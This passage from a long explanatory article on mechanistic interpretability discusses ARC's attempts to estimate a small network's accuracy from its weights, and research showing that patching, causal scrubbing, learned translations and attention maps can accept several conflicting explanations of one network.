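which holds because both sides are a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. With a = x and b = m, the new u₄ is max(x, m) − m. Adding the new u₂ gives max(x, m), the largest number including x. Both units start at 0, so their sum is the running maximum after every step.

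| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Unit 2 is always one step behind, and unit 6 uses this lag. It computes ReLU(u₂ − x), which by the same identity is the largest number apart from the previous one, minus x. When the network reads the 4 in this example, unit 2 still holds 3, so unit 6 compares 3 with 4 and leaves out the 5. Unit 1 similarly leaves out the number two places back. These *leave-one-out maxima* are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

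ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden units, while the trained network has only 16.

### Why the features did not give an estimate

ARC had explained five units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The formulas for the five units are also approximate, and their errors matter more for units that build on others.

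An exact running maximum never makes a mistake, so it can't explain why the network fails on 4.7% of lists rather than 1% or 20%. The failure rate depends on how the approximation errors combine with the 11 unexplained units. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine features like the running maximum with the case-by-case method it used on the smaller networks, and that this process would have to be mostly automated.

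Two readers extended the analysis in the comments on ARC's post. One found that four units closely follow a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest, which is set to zero if negative. The weights depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the units' activity, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data.

The other reader found that almost any ablation greatly reduced accuracy, so the network uses nearly all its units. According to this reader, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the list, and the output weights convert its position on the spiral into a position in the list. An adjustment about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

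The same reader also set every number except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. This made the mechanism easier to see, but the rise in accuracy means that the network's mistakes depend on the other eight numbers. An account based on the simplified lists covers only cases where the network makes no errors, so it isn't enough to estimate the network's accuracy on the original lists.

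Jacob Hilton of ARC asked whether the reader could turn the account into an accuracy estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader replied with a partial method. Given which units are active at each step, the whole calculation is linear, and a few directions account for most of the variation in the scores. But the method requires a different matrix for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers, and the reader did not report an accuracy estimate.

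### Later progress

ARC's challenge is to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. In a later comment, Hilton said the only specific work on the models he could recall from the previous six months was in the readers' comments, and called that progress "fairly marginal".

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers networks made only of MLP layers. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs. It then calculates each layer's averages, variances and covariances, and their equivalents for larger groups of units, from those of the layer before. It is more efficient than sampling when the layers are wide, but the paper leaves open whether any method can beat sampling for very deep networks, for narrow ones at high precision, or for trained ones.

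The AlgZoo network is narrow and trained, and it uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects this weight sharing to make even random recurrent networks much harder to analyse than random MLPs. A public contest to improve the estimates has also used random networks. Those in its second phase were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

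An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, acknowledged that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Is this more than the question needs?

Some researchers think full explanation is the wrong goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can test on practical problems. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, partly by arguing that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to work out what is going on.

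The objection has some force when the goal is to tell a genuine algorithm from a shortcut. The largest-of-four networks clearly attend to the largest number and copy it, and this would be just as clear if the best short proof guaranteed only 35% accuracy. A good estimate of accuracy also doesn't show that an algorithm is genuine. For example, a researcher could easily deduce from the weights that a network that copies the last number is right on every ascending list.

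Even an incomplete explanation can suggest a decisive test. The running maxima in the 432-parameter network never fall below zero, so they can't be used to tell which of several negative numbers is the largest. Subtracting 10 from every number in a list would normally make them all negative and leave the running maxima at zero, without changing the right answer. If the network then failed, its method would be a shortcut that relies on lists containing positive numbers. This weakness would have little effect on the measured accuracy, because only 11 in 1,024 random lists of ten have fewer than two positive numbers. The test would take minutes and needs no accuracy estimate.

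Unlike ablation, the stricter standard checks whether an explanation is complete. Ablating the units of the 432-parameter network shows that nearly all of them matter, but not how much of their joint behaviour an explanation accounts for. An estimate of accuracy from the weights has to account for all of that behaviour, including the mistakes. Sampling also provides a natural baseline for the estimate, which the percentage of loss recovered in causal scrubbing lacked. A deduction can also apply to new inputs. Once a researcher has deduced that a network copies the last number, the same reasoning gives its accuracy on unordered lists as well as ascending ones, without further tests.

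However, the method that eventually meets ARC's challenge may not show people which procedure the network uses. ARC does not require its explanations to be readable, and expects they could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. It calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". An algorithm could use such an explanation to estimate how often the network fails on a new kind of list, but a researcher who wanted to know why it fails would still have to find features like the running maximum.

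## Why passing the tests does not single out one explanation

Few explanations have yet led to a good estimate of a network's accuracy. Patching and causal scrubbing are easier tests to pass, and several explanations of the same network can all pass them, even when the researcher makes none of the mistakes that spoil a single ablation. In a small enough network, a program can count the explanations that pass.

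### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained MLPs on logical functions of two inputs. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each.

XOR can be built from simpler operations in more than one way. One method checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks separately for each of the two cases where the answer is 1.

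| A, B | A OR B | A AND B | (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A | (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods of computing XOR always give the right answer, so their outputs can't distinguish them, but patching an intermediate value from one run into another can. If a network computes "A OR B" and "A AND B", patching either value between the runs on 0, 1 and 1, 0 changes nothing, because each value is the same for both inputs. But if a network computes "A AND NOT B", patching that value from the run on 0, 1 into the run on 1, 0 replaces a 1 with a 0, and the answer becomes 0.

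Méloux and colleagues ran two searches. In the *circuit search*, they ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit's activity as the output of a logical operation on the units feeding into it. In the *formula search*, they started from a formula for XOR and tried to match its intermediate values to groups of units. A match passed if patching those units always had the effect the formula predicts.

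In the first network, the circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The formula search tried only two formulas, and both passed, with a combined 159 matches.

Larger networks had far more explanations. With two units per hidden layer, the circuit search found a median of 38 explanations and the formula search found a median of 8. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match from the formula search, and none had exactly one explanation from the circuit search. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the numbers, but adding functions beyond four did not clearly lower them further.

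### How much do the explanations disagree?

The totals overstate how much the readings differ. In another XOR network, the circuit search found 114,230 readings of 59 circuits, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. In half of them, one first-layer unit computes "not both" and another computes "neither". In the other half, the two units swap roles.

This is possible because the interpretation of each unit depends on the listed cut-off. Each unit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1, so a low cut-off gives "not both" and a high one gives "neither". The two units seem to track how many inputs are 1, and the choice between interpretations arises only because the search requires every unit to have a yes-or-no meaning.

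Patching rules out many of these alternatives. If a unit only computes "not both", its values on 0, 0 and 0, 1 should be interchangeable. The circuit search did not check this, but the formula search did, and it rejected 52 of 56 formulas for this network. The four that passed all combine "at least one" with "not both". Two of them differ only in labeling, with one treating high activity as "not both" and the other treating low activity as "both". The other two just repeat one of the checks. The formula that detects each case separately failed. For this network, the tests seem to have settled the general method but not which units carry it out.

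Every surviving explanation gives the right answer on all four inputs, so each describes a genuine algorithm. The choice between them would matter more on a task with too many inputs to check.

Méloux and colleagues also question whether a single explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it is hard to justify rejecting an explanation only because it uses one more unit.

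Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 784 inputs, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about layers of realistic width.

### A translation that does the work itself

The formula search assigned each value to whole units. Researchers often use a more flexible *translation*, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variables of a proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, translates both sets of activations, copies the numbers for one variable from one run into the other, translates back and lets the network finish. Training adjusts the translation so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

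Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the translation can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of digits can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
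- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a translation that makes the network pass perfectly.

The network described earlier finds the largest number in an ascending list by copying the last one. A genuine algorithm might instead take the larger of the first two numbers and compare it with the third. Its intermediate value is 4 on the list 1 4 7 and 8 on the list 2 8 9. If the 8 replaces the 4 while the algorithm runs on 1 4 7, it compares 8 with 7 and answers 8.

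The network never compares anything. But if its layers keep all three digits, a flexible translation can do the comparison itself. It can identify the two lists, compute that the answer should be 8, and produce activations that make the network copy an 8. The network then passes as an implementation of the comparison algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such translations. In one task, a network is given two pairs of vectors and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. Under their most flexible translation, an untrained network matched an algorithm for this task on over 80% of swaps.

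They also tested language models on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. It scored 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. A network with random weights has not learned a method for choosing names, so the translation must have supplied one.

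### Restricting the translation

The usual reply is to allow only linear translations, which in these experiments means rotations and reflections of the activations. On the largest language model, the score with a linear translation rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and was close to perfect only at the end. A flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout training.

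This restriction assumes that a network stores each variable along fixed directions in its activations. That is reasonable for some toy networks, such as modular addition networks, which represent numbers as points on circles, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in other ways. A linear translation could miss a variable that such a network uses.

On the task with pairs of vectors, the scores with linear translations fell sharply in the third layer, as if the intermediate variables were no longer there, while the scores with the flexible translation were nearly perfect in every layer. Neither result is reliable unless we know how the network stores the variables, and Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between linear and flexible translations.

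Restricting the translation to a linear one does not guarantee a correct result either. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The misleading carry patch in Llama 3.1 8B also came from a trained search for directions.

Testing on new kinds of input is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, and the score was low. Running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline, as it does for probes. Researchers can also avoid training a translation, as in the main patches on the digit-addition networks.

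### Attention that can look like almost anything

Even without a translation, studying one part of a network at a time can mislead a researcher. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined networks on the same task that Friedman and colleagues used, predicting the next bracket in strings with several bracket types. One might expect a head to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

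Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and nesting depth. A matched pair has no effect on which brackets can come next, so for the predictions to be right at every length, the contributions of its two brackets to the second layer's attention output must add up to zero. If each pair left a small remainder, a thousand copies of the pair would leave a thousand times as much, which would outweigh the information about the bracket that still needs closing.

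Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that gives every token the same weight. In the string `([]`, for example, the opening square bracket could contribute a vector **v** and the closing one −**v**. These cancel, leaving only the round bracket's contribution, so the MLP can determine that the next closing bracket must be round. A rescaling step removes the effect of averaging over more tokens in longer strings. The method works for strings of any length as long as the nesting depth is limited, even though the attention map is featureless. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform were over 99% accurate.

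Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with one ordinary head per layer. All reached at least 97% accuracy in distribution, but most of their attention maps did not show the expected pattern. The researchers compared maps by summing the squared differences between their entries. On one string of 16 brackets, the average difference between networks with different random starting weights was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random maps. Giving the networks a fixed first layer of the simple kind in the theorem reduced the difference to 0.24.

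These networks have different attention maps but could still be using the same algorithm, since all of them could be relying on cancellation. In networks with the simple first layer, Wen and colleagues measured how far matched pairs were from cancelling. The further they were, the worse the network did on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Both cancellation and accuracy on long strings improved when training penalized the network for changing its predictions after an extra balanced string was added at the start. Cancellation depends on the attention scores, the values and the first layer together, so an attention map alone cannot show whether it occurs.

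Inspecting a single weight matrix can also fail to distinguish networks that behave differently. Wen and colleagues proved that removing different connections from a large random transformer can produce two such networks with an identical weight matrix at any one chosen place.

### Mistaking a function for an algorithm

Causal scrubbing tests how the parts of a network work together, but only in as much detail as the explanation gives. If the explanation is that one part sorts a list, scrubbing will accept any method of sorting inside that part. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that this is easy to forget when a function has an obvious algorithm.

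For positive numbers, for instance, *x* is greater than *y* exactly when *x*² is greater than *y*². A network that compares squares would therefore pass every test that uses only positive numbers, but given −3 and 2 it would wrongly pick −3 as the greater. According to the post, an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

The remedy is to describe the steps inside each part. One experiment in the post used scrubbing to test explanations with all 24 possible orders on a hand-built program that added four digits one after another. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, because the program adds those two first. Other orders gave a higher loss, so scrubbing can distinguish methods that compute the same total if the explanation specifies the intermediate sums.

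Errors can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the task is XOR, but the network always outputs the first input, so it is wrong half the time. Suppose also that the proposed explanation is that only the second input matters, which is false. Scrubbing then replaces the first input at random, and the network is still wrong half the time. The average loss is unchanged, so the explanation appears to recover 100% of it. Comparing the losses on individual input pairs would reveal the mistake. This can hardly happen with a network that is almost always right, because scrubbing can't improve answers that are already correct.

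### Looking for what independent runs share

If many explanations fit a single network, some of them may describe accidents of one training run. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, therefore looks for structure that recurs in networks with different random starting weights. The method has four steps:

1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs, and calculate how small changes to them would affect the output.
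2. Find the few directions that both vary a lot and strongly affect the output. These form the *core*.
3. Check that keeping only the core preserves accuracy, and that removing it reduces accuracy to about chance.
4. Fit a matrix that predicts how the core's values change from one step to the next. Its eigenvalues show whether repeated steps make the values grow, shrink or rotate.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token is one of four states and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each network's 64-dimensional activations contained a three-dimensional core. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, but after a linear change of coordinates they matched with correlations of about 0.99. The eigenvalues were also close to those of the process that generated the data.

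Much of this agreement follows from the task. A good predictor only has to record which of the four states it is in. Four points span three dimensions, and once any two such sets of points are centred, a linear change of coordinates can map one onto the other. The order in which the states follow one another then determines the eigenvalues. A network that looked up the current state in a table would have the same kind of core.

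The modular addition experiment is more informative. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. Their cores formed as accuracy on unseen pairs rose, after about 800 passes through the data. At the same time, the eigenvalues for the effect of adding 1 moved onto the unit circle, which indicates rotation. Nanda and colleagues had found rotations in such networks by looking for a trigonometric method, but Schiffman's procedure found them without assuming such a method. The three networks used different sets of rotations, so they shared the type of structure but not its details.

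But rotation doesn't identify the algorithm. Adding 1 moves the 53 possible answers round in a single cycle, so even a network with a separate direction for each answer would have eigenvalues on the unit circle. Clocks and Pizzas should both show rotation. The result describes how the network represents the sum more than how it computes it.

The core also changed with further training. When weight decay continued, it grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 and came to include nearly all of the 26 possible rotations. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed small. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours spreading the lead across many rotations. If one rotation supplies a lead of 10, the penalty is proportional to 100, but if ten rotations supply 1 each, it is proportional to only 10.

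A shortcut can also recur in every training run. With one choice of starting weights, all of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks became single-stage, the type that fails on shuffled sequences of consecutive integers. The features those networks share would describe the weaker method. Networks trained on the same data are exposed to the same regularities, so agreement between them is poor evidence that a method is genuine. It would be more useful to compare them with networks trained on data where the suspected shortcut fails.

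### When two networks have the same explanation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same method without first identifying it. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample some. For each of two networks, they make variants by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether each network's variants have activations more like those of other variants of the same network or those of the other network's variants. They measure similarity by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other.

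If the two networks use the same method, each comparison should be close to a coin toss. The score, called *congruity*, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, with two comparisons each, and s is the number of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is at least as close. If that happens in half the comparisons, s equals n and the score is 1. If it happens every time, s is 2n and the score is 0.

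Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known methods, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

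They then compared how language models supply the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, though two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

The method depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, but Méloux and colleagues showed that a network can have many valid circuits. It also relies on linear similarity, so two modular addition networks that follow the same trigonometric algorithm with different frequencies would probably count as different, because no linear function turns one frequency's circle into another's. Schiffman would treat them as two versions of the same algorithm, so whether they count as different depends partly on how much detail an explanation should include.

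High congruity also doesn't show that the shared method is a genuine algorithm, since two networks that both copy the last number should match very well. Comparing new networks with a reference network whose method is already known would be more useful. The 270 bracket networks that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained would be a good test case, because their answers on unusual strings suggest which rule each one follows.
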